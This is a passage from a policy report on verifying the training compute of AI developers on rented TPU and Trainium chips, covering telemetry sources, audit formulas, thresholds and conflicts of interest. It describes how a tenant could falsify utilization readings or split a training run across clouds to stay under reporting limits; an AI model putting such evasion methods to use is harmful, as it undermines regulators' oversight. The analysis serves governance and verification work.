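Bindplane's *AWS Neuron*, a guide from a telemetry software company, defines the utilization of a NeuronCore (one of the computing cores in a Trainium chip) as the fraction of time it was in use. This is closer to Google's duty cycle than to its TensorCore utilization. A Trainium core at 100 percent utilization may be working well below its peak rate, so a regulator should not compare this figure directly with a TPU's TensorCore utilization.

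neuron-monitor also reports a figure called "flops", which is a rate for the reporting period, not an amount. Each report includes the exact length of that period. A tenant could multiply the rate by the length and add up the results, which would give an estimated total for the whole job. At the default setting, 90 days would produce about 1.56 million reports for each machine. This is nearer to a FLOP meter than anything in Google's standard metrics, provided the tenant keeps the reports and the rate itself is sound.

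### Where Trainium's FLOP figure comes from

AWS does not explain how neuron-monitor obtains its FLOP rate. The tool lists the rate among its readings for each program, not in its "hardware counters" group, which contains only memory errors. In AWS's *Neuron System Tools*, the February 2023 release notes announce support for "model FLOPS", and the March notes describe "effective FLOPs". Both phrases suggest a count of the operations that the model needs.

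AWS's *neuron_ds.h*, a reference for programmers, describes how the runtime software stores its measurements. Each program opens its own area of shared memory and can add any amount to a counter for a particular core. Other programs can read that area but cannot write to it.

Each time the chip finishes an execution, the runtime probably adds the compiler's operation count for that execution to the counter. The compiler has the size of every grid in a program, so it can work out how many operations one execution requires. The names AWS has used make this method more likely, but the reference does not rule out that the runtime copies a hardware tally into the counter instead.

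A FLOP count from the hardware can be higher than one based on the model. Multiplying the two 1,000-by-1,000 grids in the earlier example needs about 2 billion FLOP. If the software pads each side to 1,024 to suit the hardware, the chip performs about 2.15 billion, or about 7 percent more.

The source of the count also affects who could change it. If the runtime takes the count from the compiled program, a tenant who learned how to edit it there could halve the reported FLOP without changing what the chip computes, even though the runtime adds up the counts correctly.

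AWS offers stronger hardware evidence through its profiler, Neuron Explorer, which records the instructions the chip executes during a chosen run or session. AWS's *Neuron Explorer Glossary* defines "raw_flops" as the literal number of floating-point operations the hardware executed. According to AWS's guide to the tool, hardware utilization is also calculated from all the instructions the matrix unit received. The chip therefore appears to record instructions, which software then converts into FLOP. AWS does not document a circuit that counts FLOP directly.

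A detailed profile is impractical as a permanent meter, partly because it reserves about 5 gigabytes of memory on a Trainium2 chip. But a verifier could use a short profile to check neuron-monitor's longer record. If the profiler counted 7 percent more operations than neuron-monitor over the same ten minutes, the verifier could raise neuron-monitor's total by 7 percent for the rest of a steady run. Both counts would have to be in the same units, because the profiler also reports an adjusted figure that counts each 8-bit operation as half an operation. A job with 10^25 raw 8-bit operations would have an adjusted total of 5 × 10^24.

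### The driver's files and the Nitro layer

The Neuron driver, which connects the guest's operating system to the chip, also provides readings as small files that any program in the guest can open. They cover memory use and errors, the time each core has been in use, and power as a share of the chip's maximum. According to Bindplane, the power figure changes only about once a minute. It does not measure computation, but a chip that drew nearly full power for weeks while reporting very few FLOP would deserve a closer look.

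According to AWS, a recent version of the driver adds information about throttling for Trainium2 and Trainium3. Throttling means that the hardware temporarily slows itself to keep power, current and heat within safe levels. For example, after a quiet period, the matrix unit of a Trainium2 core starts at about half its maximum utilization and takes about 3 microseconds to reach full speed. Multiplying a core's time in use by its peak rate would therefore overestimate the work done. Throttling data could reduce that error, but the driver is in the guest, so the tenant controls these files as well.

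Amazon runs guests on Nitro, a combination of hardware and software. In a conference presentation, AWS (2026) describes Nitro's three main parts: Nitro cards that handle storage and networking, a small hypervisor that keeps the guests separate, and a security chip that protects the machine's firmware. Amazon's staff cannot log in to the hypervisor.

With Nitro, Amazon can tell which guest has which machine, and how much data passes through the Nitro cards to storage or to other machines. Those traffic totals could leave out much of the data that moves during training, because Trainium chips in the same server communicate over NeuronLink, a separate connection.

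AWS also promises that no person or service at the company can access data while a customer's virtual machine is using it, and it hired the British security firm NCC Group to review Nitro's design. This promise protects a tenant's model and data, but it leaves open whether Nitro can read a Trainium chip's activity counters, because a count of busy cycles need not reveal anything about the data. AWS's descriptions of Nitro don't mention reading these counters. Unless Amazon has an undisclosed way to read them, its own records can establish that a tenant had the chips, but not how many operations the chips performed.

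### Who can alter each reading

The table below covers chips that a tenant rents. The vendor can change any of its own software through updates, so the third column lists who has day-to-day control.

| Where the reading is | What it covers | Who can alter it | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU circuits and firmware | Busy cycles, operations, memory traffic | Google | Nobody, until software reads it |
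| libtpu, in the guest | Duty cycle, memory use | Tenant, through settings or modified software | Tenant, if it saves the values |
| AI Telemetry Collector, in the guest | libtpu's readings, TensorCore and memory bandwidth utilization | Tenant | Google by default; tenant, if it sends itself a copy |
| Cloud Monitoring | Readings received from the collector | Google | Google, with access for the tenant |
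| Google's systems beneath the guest | Allocation and machine health; probably power and network traffic | Google | Google |
| neuron-monitor, in the guest | Time in use, FLOP rate, completed executions, memory errors | Tenant | Tenant, if it saves the reports |
| Neuron driver files, in the guest | Memory use, errors, time in use, power, throttling | Tenant | Tenant, if it records them |
| Neuron Explorer profile | Instructions executed during a chosen run or session | Tenant | Tenant |
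| CloudWatch | Readings that the tenant has sent | Tenant before sending; Amazon afterward | Amazon, with access for the tenant |
| Nitro, beneath the guest | Allocation, storage and network traffic | Amazon | Amazon |

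## How well can the cloud operator account for compute from its own records?

Google and Amazon can calculate a firm upper limit on a customer's computation from the records they already keep for assigning machines and billing. To estimate how much of that limit the customer used, they also need to know how heavily the customer used the chips and in which number format. Neither company's records cover what the customer did in another cloud.

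### What the operator already has

To rent out a chip, a cloud company must record which machine it assigned to which account, and when the rental began and ended. Collecting this information requires no new hardware and no help from the tenant. A tenant who stops the telemetry collector in its virtual machine still appears in the allocation log and gets a bill.

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. They learned that providers often also collect data on accelerator utilization and communication between machines, because it helps them improve their services.

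How Google rents out Ironwood chips also makes it easy to match measurements to tenants. According to Google Cloud, every Ironwood virtual machine takes up a whole host computer with its four chips. If Google measures that computer's power draw, the reading therefore belongs to a single tenant. A full pod has 2,304 such machines. The allocation records also show which chips were in the same slice, and so which had fast enough connections to work on one job.

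Developers' own records can be less complete than the cloud operator's. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads drawings of molecules, covers about 25 training runs. Timing logs survived for about 318 hours of training, and the researchers estimated the rest, which brought the total to 370 to 410 hours. They did not report utilization, partly because that would have required a verified count of the accelerators. A cloud company renting them the machines would have had both the hours and the count.

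### Two ways to estimate a total

Heim and colleagues call the computation available to a customer its "compute budget", and propose two ways to estimate it.

The theoretical estimate needs only allocation or billing data. The operator adds up the peak rates of the accelerators it assigned, then multiplies by the time the customer had them and by an assumed average utilization. Without the utilization factor, the result is an upper limit. Providers bill for on-demand machines in units from a second to an hour, which is precise enough because rounding a 90-day rental up by an hour adds less than 0.05 percent. Reservations can last for months, and a customer may pay for reserved chips that it never starts, so the allocation log gives a tighter limit than the bill for reservations.

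Researchers use the same method on their own work. *Piccolo* (2026), a paper on AI models that make decisions, reports about 6,300 accelerator-hours for training its 27-billion-parameter model. Multiplying those hours by a reference rate of 123 trillion FLOP/s gives 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The paper presents this as a peak-equivalent figure because the number of operations actually performed depends on the speed achieved. The total includes exploratory attempts, so a regulator applying a threshold to "a training run" would have to decide whether to count them.

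The empirical estimate uses measured utilization instead of an assumed figure. The operator multiplies each accelerator's utilization by its time in use and its peak rate. If it has no utilization readings, it can estimate more roughly from network traffic or electricity consumption. An accelerator draws far more power when working than when idle, but power does not rise in proportion to the work, so the operator would have to calibrate the relationship for each type of chip.

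Google is better placed than Amazon to make an empirical estimate of its tenants' compute, because Google receives utilization readings by default and Amazon does not. If a tenant does not share its Trainium readings, Amazon may have to use the theoretical method instead.

### Which records a customer could falsify

Heim and colleagues sort the available data by whether operators already collect it and how a customer might get around it:

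| Kind of data | Examples | Does the operator already collect it? | What the customer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment card, IP address | Yes | Fake much of it |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes | Little or nothing |
| Cluster | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Change how the job runs, probably making it slower |
| Node (one machine) | Accelerator utilization, memory traffic | Some operators do | Change how the job runs, probably making it slower |
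| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | The operator normally cannot inspect it |

Billing data is the hardest to falsify, and it is enough to set an upper limit on the compute a customer used. An empirical estimate depends on cluster and node data, which customers can influence. Heim and colleagues expect the cost of slowing down a training run to discourage many customers from manipulating this data, since a large run can cost tens of millions of dollars.

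That deterrent is weaker for utilization readings on rented TPUs and Trainium chips, because a tenant could falsify the readings inside its virtual machine without changing or slowing its training job. Readings that the operator takes outside the virtual machine, such as power use, don't have this weakness.

The customer data matters because the operator totals compute by account, and one developer may rent through several companies that appear unrelated. Heim and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which investigate who really owns their riskier customers. Few customers rent enough chips to train the largest models, so an operator could examine each of them closely.

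### An audit built from these records

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turn compute accounting into a procedure for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. They imagine a rule under which foreign cloud companies could buy American chips only if they limited how much computation they sold to certain customers. A "compute provisioning audit" would check whether a company had kept to the limit. The central formula is

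compute in FLOP = peak FLOP/s × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

The procedure has four steps:

1. The cloud provider gathers its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer, along with utilization or power readings if it has them.
2. It applies the formula to each customer. If it cannot measure utilization, it uses a default value or estimates the computation from power consumption.
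3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares them with the total accelerator-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year it reports every customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor, with supporting records.

The formula works only if the utilization figure covers the same seconds as "active seconds". The earlier chip was busy for four seconds out of ten and had a utilization of 20 percent over the whole ten. Multiplying 20 percent by ten seconds correctly gives the equivalent of two seconds at peak. Multiplying it by the four active seconds gives only 0.8, because that counts the idle time twice. An auditor would need to check that the two figures cover the same period before comparing providers' totals.

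Comparing billed chip-hours with the listed jobs could reveal missing jobs. If a customer paid for a million chip-hours and the listed jobs account for 700,000, the provider has to explain the other 300,000. But this check requires a bill. When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, it may have only allocation logs, and an auditor would need some other way to tell whether those were complete.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit "Novel" for maturity, meaning nobody yet uses it for export controls or other verification. They rate its effectiveness "Medium", meaning it would provide meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. They rate its access requirements "Relatively Invasive", a category for methods that need limited or remote access to a company's facilities or systems. They rate on-site inspections of chips "High" for effectiveness and "Invasive" for access. The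 ratings are their own judgments, and they did not test the methods.

Avellar and Grunewald chose methods that could be in place within about a year. The audit fits that timetable because providers already have most of the data, but the provider also performs every step, including the calculation. They acknowledge that most of their methods depend partly on trusting the company that supplies the documents. An outsider may have reasons to doubt a company that also designed the chip.

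### Ninety days on a full Ironwood pod

A single example shows how much depends on each term in the formula. Google Cloud gives an Ironwood pod 9,216 chips, each with an 8-bit peak of 4,614 trillion FLOP/s. Together they reach 42.5 exaFLOP/s, or 42.5 × 10^18 operations per second. If a tenant rents the whole pod for 90 days, the ceiling is

9,216 chips × 4.614 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP

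The revoked US executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Whether this tenant passed that line depends on the pod's utilization and on the number format:

| Utilization | All work in 8-bit format | All work in 16-bit format |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ceiling) | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 60% | 2.0 × 10^26 | 9.9 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 1.3 × 10^26 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
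| 30% | 9.9 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

The run crosses the threshold at a utilization of about 30.2 percent in 8-bit format and 60.5 percent in 16-bit format, although the chips, dates and bill are the same in every row.

The operator can still use chip-hours alone to rule out most customers as having reached 10^26 FLOP. One Ironwood chip can perform at most 1.66 × 10^19 operations in an hour, so a tenant with fewer than 6 million chip-hours cannot have reached that total on those chips. A full pod takes 27 days to accumulate 6 million chip-hours. At Amazon's published peak for a 144-chip Trainium3 system, a tenant with 35 or fewer of these systems for 90 days would also stay below 10^26 FLOP. An operator could run this check on every account and look closely only at the few that remained.

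The tenant in the example has 19.9 million chip-hours, so it would need a closer look. Accurate utilization readings for the whole run would settle most cases, but an operator without them has to choose a default, which can determine whether the tenant has to report the run. Heim and colleagues use 34 percent in one of their calculations. Applying that figure to this pod in 8-bit format gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the chips had actually averaged 28 percent, the true figure would be 9.3 × 10^25, and the tenant would have to report a run that was below the threshold.

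The number format is easy to overlook. Google promoted an Ironwood pod as more than 24 times as powerful as El Capitan, then the world's most powerful supercomputer. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* points out that this compared 8-bit calculations on Ironwood with 64-bit calculations on El Capitan.

A training run can also mix formats. Suppose the pod spends half its time on 8-bit work and half on 16-bit work, at 40 percent of peak for each format. The total is then 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, while an all-8-bit run at the same utilization would be well over it. To calculate the total, Google would need to know how the time was divided, but the usage metrics it documents for TPUs do not break activity down by format. Heim and colleagues list counters that separate operations by format as a direct measurement of compute, but note that operators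 do not usually collect such detailed data on individual customers and would have to explain the collection clearly in their terms of service.

A regulator could accept some of this uncertainty if it set the rules in advance. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends letting developers use reasonable estimates when exact figures are impractical, provided they document their methods. Regulators or standards bodies could then publish approved methods and acceptable margins of error. Operators would benefit most from a default utilization for each type of chip and a rule for runs whose number format is unknown. Using the 8-bit peak for those runs would be cautious, since it would overstate some of them but would not understate an ordinary 16-bit run.

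### Why the developer's figure may differ from the operator's

A regulator might compare the operator's total with the developer's declared total. These figures can differ even when both parties report honestly, because developers often calculate how many operations their model needed, while the operator estimates how many the chips performed.

The largest predictable difference comes from recomputation. Training a language model involves a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions from text, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns). *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses a common approximation in which the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a fragment of text) and the backward pass takes 4, for a total of 6.

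The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and for a large model these can fill the chip's memory. Developers can save space by discarding many of them and recalculating them during the backward pass. If the chip repeats the whole forward pass, it performs 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a third more than the standard count.

For a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens, the standard count is

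6 × 10^12 parameters × 1.4 × 10^13 tokens = 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP

With full recomputation, the chips perform 1.12 × 10^26 operations. The developer would declare a run below the 10^26 threshold and the operator would measure one above it, so a law that sets such a threshold has to state whether repeated work counts. Recomputing the forward pass once explains a gap of up to a third between the two figures. If the operator's figure were twice the developer's, a regulator could ask about failed attempts, padding, or jobs the developer left out.

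Developers can also miscount. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a tool used to count FLOP for its runs left out some of the multiplications in the attention step, where a model relates different parts of its input to each other. The paper recalculates the affected runs with its own formula. An operator's estimate from chip-hours and utilization does not depend on the developer's counting tool, so it could help catch such mistakes.

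### Which job used the computation

A customer's total compute is an upper limit for any single job. If the Ironwood pod performed 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, it could have trained one model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold, trained three models with about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP each, or answered users' questions the whole time.

Operators could narrow down what a customer is running by looking at patterns of use. Heim and colleagues expect a very large training run to keep tens of thousands of accelerators working at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication among them and little traffic to the internet. They suggest asking customers with enough hardware for such a run to declare what they are doing, checking each declaration with an automated classifier, and investigating the doubtful cases.

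In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy from readings such as power, temperature and utilization. But they tested it only on Nvidia GPUs, and someone would have to repeat the work on TPUs and Trainium chips, whose readings differ. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator.

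*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more demanding approach, in which the data center keeps a registry of what its chips were doing. A verifier picks some of the recorded jobs and has parts of them rerun in a data center that both sides trust. If the results match, those chip-hours are accounted for. The verifier repeats this until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run.

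For the Ironwood pod, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 6 million chip-hours, even if every chip runs at its 8-bit peak. The tenant has 19.9 million chip-hours, so it would have to account for about 13.9 million, or 70 percent, before the remainder was too small to hide such a run. This method doesn't require an estimate of utilization, but the verifier's data center needs the tenant's code and probably its model, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart consider a mutually trusted data center difficult to create.

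### Customers with more than one cloud

Large developers already use several clouds for ordinary business reasons. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs Claude on TPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and also uses Trainium. Google's and Amazon's records therefore each cover only part of Anthropic's computation, and the TPUs bought for Anthropic's use add a third set of records.

A developer trying to avoid a threshold could split a single training run among providers. The simplest way is to train for a while in one cloud, copy the partly trained model to another, and continue there. If the 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP run from the example were split evenly between two cloud operators, each operator would see 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

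Heim and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to split the training of a much larger model among providers so that each part stays below the threshold. Each new generation of leading models has usually needed about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, the next one would have to be split among more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips. The argument is sound for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but it does not cover a run only slightly above the threshold, for which two providers would be enough.

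*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes combining cloud providers' records. Each provider would verify its customers' identities and report their large jobs to the other providers or to a central body. The suggested cutoff for a large job is 10^24 operations, far below the legal threshold. The method then adds up a customer's jobs that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total is too high, it flags the customer for inspection.

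It also flags customers whose rate of computation is too high, whatever their total so far. Seferis and Fist would set this limit so that anyone who stayed below it would need at least three or four years to train a leading model. Spreading 10^26 FLOP over three years gives about 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the 8-bit peak of about 230 Ironwood chips. A tenant with a 256-chip slice, one thirty-sixth of a pod, would exceed the limit.

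Inspectors using this method would therefore visit many customers who had done nothing wrong. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider a missed training run worse than an unnecessary inspection, and because few companies can afford to train the largest models. Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, so the number of inspections would probably be manageable.

Seferis and Fist argue for their method but have not tested it on real cloud records. They argue, for example, that a customer can disguise a job by adding activity but cannot reduce the total computation, the rate of computation or the network bandwidth that training requires. They say the method fails in one case, when the separate parts of a training run exchange almost no data. Researchers have trained small models with about 500 times less communication than usual, but Seferis and Fist think even a thousandfold reduction would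 leave enough traffic to detect in a very large run.

Avellar and Grunewald also conclude that their audit would need a system for cloud companies to share information, like those banks use to detect fraud. The companies are under little pressure to build one. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, notes that no binding rule makes US providers check who their customers are or tell the government what they find. If a developer split a run between TPUs and Trainium today, Google and Amazon could each estimate the compute used on their own chips, but neither would have to report its estimate to anyone who could add the two together.

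## Why might an outsider doubt the operator's figures?

An outsider might doubt the operator's estimates because they depend on records that Google and Amazon keep themselves. Both companies can profit when an AI developer's computation looks small, and no paying customer checks the figures for the companies' own models. Google and Amazon also decide what their counters measure, and for years few people outside the two companies could test the chips. These doubts are more serious for Google's own models than for the chips it rents out.

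### What Google and Amazon stand to gain

When Google trains Gemini, it is both the developer and the operator. Crossing a compute threshold could subject Google to reporting duties, extra safety tests or a delayed release. Patel and colleagues note that Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, so no outside cloud would have a record of the run.

Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the developer and operator are one firm or close partners, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. They give Google as an example of a single firm, and Anthropic and Amazon as an example of close partners. They do not accuse any of these companies of such collusion.

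The ties between Anthropic and its clouds have grown since Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, gives these figures from its prospectus:

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic (non-voting) | 13.4% | 14.6% |
| Value at the offer price | About $147 billion | About $161 billion |
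| Anthropic's minimum spending | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Average per year | About $16.5 billion | About $11 billion |
| Competing AI models | Gemini | Nova |

Both clouds also keep a fee when customers buy Claude through them. Google has a further stake in Anthropic's growth because it can make $30 billion of additional funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

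Suppose a regulator delayed Anthropic's next model after finding that the company had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic's share price fell by 5 percent. Google's stake would lose about $7.4 billion in value and Amazon's about $8.1 billion. Google's loss would exceed five months of Anthropic's minimum payments.

However, Google and Amazon also compete with Anthropic. Either company might welcome a delay to the next Claude model, and so prefer to overstate Anthropic's computation. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls these conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate." It also warns that the cloud companies may learn things about its operations that help their own products, which is another reason to send them little telemetry.

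These mixed motives make it hard to predict whether an operator's figure for Anthropic would be too high or too low. If Google's figure for Gemini is wrong, it is probably too low, since Google would usually benefit from a lower figure.

If a law did not specify whether repeated forward passes count, Google could report a lower total without lying by leaving them out. If the operator and developer were separate companies, a regulator might see both totals and ask about the difference, but Google, as both, would probably submit only one.

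An outright false report would be harder to sustain. Google's engineers need accurate allocation, power and fault records to run the machines, so Google would have to keep the true records and prepare false ones for the regulator. Anyone who had seen both could expose the false report. Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme for this reason, but perhaps few employees would see both the report and the raw records. In the longer term, Heim and colleagues also want rules that keep operators sufficiently independent of their customers.

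People have allegedly gone to great lengths to deceive inspectors of AI hardware. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that the group smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The case concerns the servers' location rather than how much they were used, but it suggests that a verifier should not rule out a deception just because it would take a lot of work.

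### Use without a bill

A bill is useful evidence because the buyer gains from an undercount and the seller from an overcount. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic pays Google $1.60 per hour for each rented Ironwood chip. At that price, the full Ironwood pod in the earlier example would cost about $32 million for 90 days. If Google billed 5 percent too many chip-hours, the tenant would overpay by $1.6 million and have good reason to complain, and Google would lose the same amount if it billed 5 percent too few. A chip-hour count that both companies accept is therefore probably close to correct.

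When Google trains Gemini, there is no outside customer to dispute the chip hours. One department may charge another for the chips, but an error would only move money within the company. Larry Carvalho, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, described TPUs as "mostly for Google use", so a large part of the fleet may lack this check.

Even for rented chips, a correct bill does not guarantee a correct report to a regulator. Google and Anthropic have opposing interests in the size of the bill, but both may prefer a low FLOP figure. They could agree on a bill for the pod's 19.9 million chip-hours and still report a utilization of 28 percent when the true figure was 40 percent. For 8-bit work, that would reduce the reported total from 1.32 × 10^26 to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP without changing the payment.

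Anthropic's long contracts weaken the check further. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage." If it uses less than it has committed to buy, an error in its measured usage may not change what it pays, so neither Anthropic nor the supplier has much reason to look for one.

A bill also cannot show what the computation was for. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). By Anthropic's estimate, less than a third went to serving Claude's customers and most went to research and development. A regulator who confirmed the full amount would still not know how much of the research budget went into any one model.

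Google's outside suppliers, including Broadcom and electricity companies, want full payment, so their bills could expose Google if it denied that a whole building of chips existed. A regulator could also subtract the chip-hours that tenants rented from the total available and treat the remainder as the most Google could have used itself.

But that limit would be too loose to reveal a single training run. If Google ran a million Ironwood chips for 90 days, or 2.16 billion chip-hours, and tenants' bills accounted for 60 percent, 864 million chip-hours would be left. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 6 million chip-hours at the 8-bit peak, so more than 140 such runs would fit.

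Broadcom has a financial interest in Anthropic, so it is not a neutral source in Anthropic's case either. Rijo reports that $42 billion of Broadcom notes, at 9 percent interest, help pay Anthropic's chip rent. Broadcom also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the stock market listing.

### Who decides what a counter means

A vendor decides which events a counter counts, how its software turns the count into a percentage, and what to call the result. It can change any of these through an update. A firmware update could change the count itself, as in the earlier example of a chip that stopped counting the time it spent waiting for data, and a software update could change the percentage even if the counter stayed the same.

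An outsider might doubt the peak rate that a chipmaker advertises. Patel and colleagues explain that Nvidia and AMD calculate the peak using the highest clock speed a chip can reach, even if the chip can hold that speed only briefly. In tests designed to run matrix multiplications as fast as possible, Nvidia's Hopper chips reached about 80 percent of their advertised peak, and AMD's MI300 series reached between 50 and 70 percent. Patel and colleagues argue that Google has had less reason to exaggerate its peak rates because it built TPUs mainly for itself. It has more reason now that it sells TPUs in competition with Nvidia's GPUs.

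A chip might have an advertised peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s but sustain only 800 trillion. A job running at 400 trillion FLOP/s would then have a utilization of 40 percent against the advertised peak and 50 percent against the sustainable one. If an update switched the calculation from the advertised peak to the sustainable one, the reported utilization would rise to 50 percent without any change in the work. A verifier who multiplied that by the advertised peak would overestimate the computation by a quarter. If an update instead switched from the sustainable peak to the advertised one, a verifier who kept using the sustainable peak would underestimate the computation by a fifth.

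Vendors can also promote new measures that sound similar to old ones. According to TechTarget, Google promises more than 97 percent "goodput" for its TPU 8t, the share of compute time that is useful. A training run that almost never stopped for faults could have a goodput of 97 percent and a utilization of 35 percent. If Google reported only the goodput, a regulator would learn very little about how many operations the chips performed.

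But the companies publish more about their designs than this argument might suggest. *A Multi-Engine Dataflow for MoE Decoding on AWS Tranium* (2026) draws on Amazon's documentation to describe Trainium3's layout. Each chip has eight cores, and each core has a grid of 128 by 128 units that multiply and add. If every unit did one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, the chip would perform

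8 cores × 128 × 128 units × 2 operations = 262,144 FLOP per tick

If each unit did only one 8-bit multiplication per tick, Amazon's 8-bit peak of about 2.5 quadrillion FLOP/s would require 9.6 billion ticks per second, far faster than any commercial processor runs. Each unit must therefore do several per tick. An outsider can work this out from published figures and ask Amazon exactly how many.

However, a verifier cannot tell from the chip's layout what its counters measure. They may know that a grid has 16,384 units and still not know whether a core counts as busy when only one unit is working.

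Google would struggle to redefine a public metric without anyone noticing. Its customers use the same readings to tune their programs, so their engineers would question an overnight jump in utilization from 40 to 50 percent if training continued at the same speed. A measurement that only Google's staff can see would not have this protection.

### Who has tested the chips

Google published a detailed evaluation of the TPU in 2017, before cloud customers could rent one, so outsiders could not repeat the tests. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) notes that every author except David Patterson had worked on the chip, and that the first four did most of the evaluation.

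Researchers can now rent the chips and run their own tests. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of accelerator, including a TPU v5e rented from Google Cloud. The team, from Harvard and Meta, ran Llama language models and small tests of individual operations. They could time work on the TPU and read its utilization through Google's own tool, but they could not get its power or temperature, both of which they could read on the Nvidia and AMD chips.

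Golden and colleagues could measure the power use of machines from two smaller vendors, Cerebras and SambaNova, because they had physical access to them. They took readings from the units that distribute electricity to the equipment. Tenants have no such access in Google's data centers. *End-to-End Throughput Benchmarking of Portable Deterministic CNN-Based Signal Processing Pipelines* (2026) had the same limitation. It compares a TPU v5e with an Nvidia RTX 5090 but gives energy figures only for the Nvidia chip.

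Speed is easier to measure independently. *Performance Benchmarking of Tensor Trains for accelerated Quantum-Inspired Homogenization* (2025) timed operations with an ordinary Python timer and averaged 100 runs of each. *SCALE-Sim TPU* (2026) simulated matrix multiplications on a 128-by-128 grid and compared the predicted clock cycles with measured times on a TPU v4. Measured time rose linearly with predicted cycles across small, medium and large multiplications, which supports the public account of how the grid works. But the relationship would still be linear if every measurement were inflated by the same proportion, so this result cannot rule out that kind of error.

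A speed comparison can also reflect the network more than the chip. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) compared TPU v6e systems with Nvidia A100 systems on five workloads. The TPUs took half as long per step on two inference workloads and longer on a third. They were 3 times as fast on one training workload and nearly 40 times as fast on the other, where the GPUs spent a larger share of their time communicating.

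*AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) collected 14 small programs from real language-model workloads and calculated how fast Trainium chips could theoretically run each one. The programs initially averaged 49 percent of peak throughput on the first Trainium and 45 percent on Trainium2. An AI system that repeatedly rewrote them raised these averages to 61 and 59 percent. These results suggest that an outsider would have reason to question an operator's claim of 90 percent utilization over a long training run.

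Much of this research still depends on the vendors. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for AWS, used AWS's profiler. *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026), a UCLA study, acknowledges support from an AWS research program, including technical advice and computing credits. A Google employee guided *Using the Whole Slice* (2026), a Stanford course study that tested an eight-chip TPU v5e. A researcher who relies on a vendor for machines may hesitate to publish evidence that the vendor's counters are faulty, though such help is normal and does not make the results wrong.

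These studies mainly measure speed or try to improve it. A regulator would need experiments that test the counters directly by running known numbers of operations in several formats and across software updates.

Large tenants have the ability and a reason to measure performance themselves. Anthropic says it uses several kinds of chip and runs each job on the most suitable one, which requires knowing how fast each chip does the work. Patel and colleagues add that Anthropic employs former Google compiler experts who know the TPU's software well.

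A tenant could use its own training logs to detect a utilization reading that is too low. Suppose a full Ironwood pod trains a model with 1 trillion parameters in 16-bit format and processes 1.4 million tokens per second. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training needs about 8.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 40 percent of the pod's peak. If Google's tool reported 20 percent, the chips would appear to have done only half the operations the training required.

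Google would therefore find it hard to mislead a tenant like Anthropic for long. But this protects the regulator only if Anthropic shares what it knows, and Anthropic might also benefit from a low figure.

### How much easier are Nvidia GPUs to check?

In an independent cloud, Nvidia designs the GPU and its counters, while another company runs the machines. Nvidia has published a direct test of its counters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) calculates utilization by multiplying the share of clock cycles in which the GPU's matrix units are active by the current clock speed as a share of its maximum. If the matrix units are active for 50 percent of cycles and the clock runs at 80 percent of its maximum, utilization is 40 percent.

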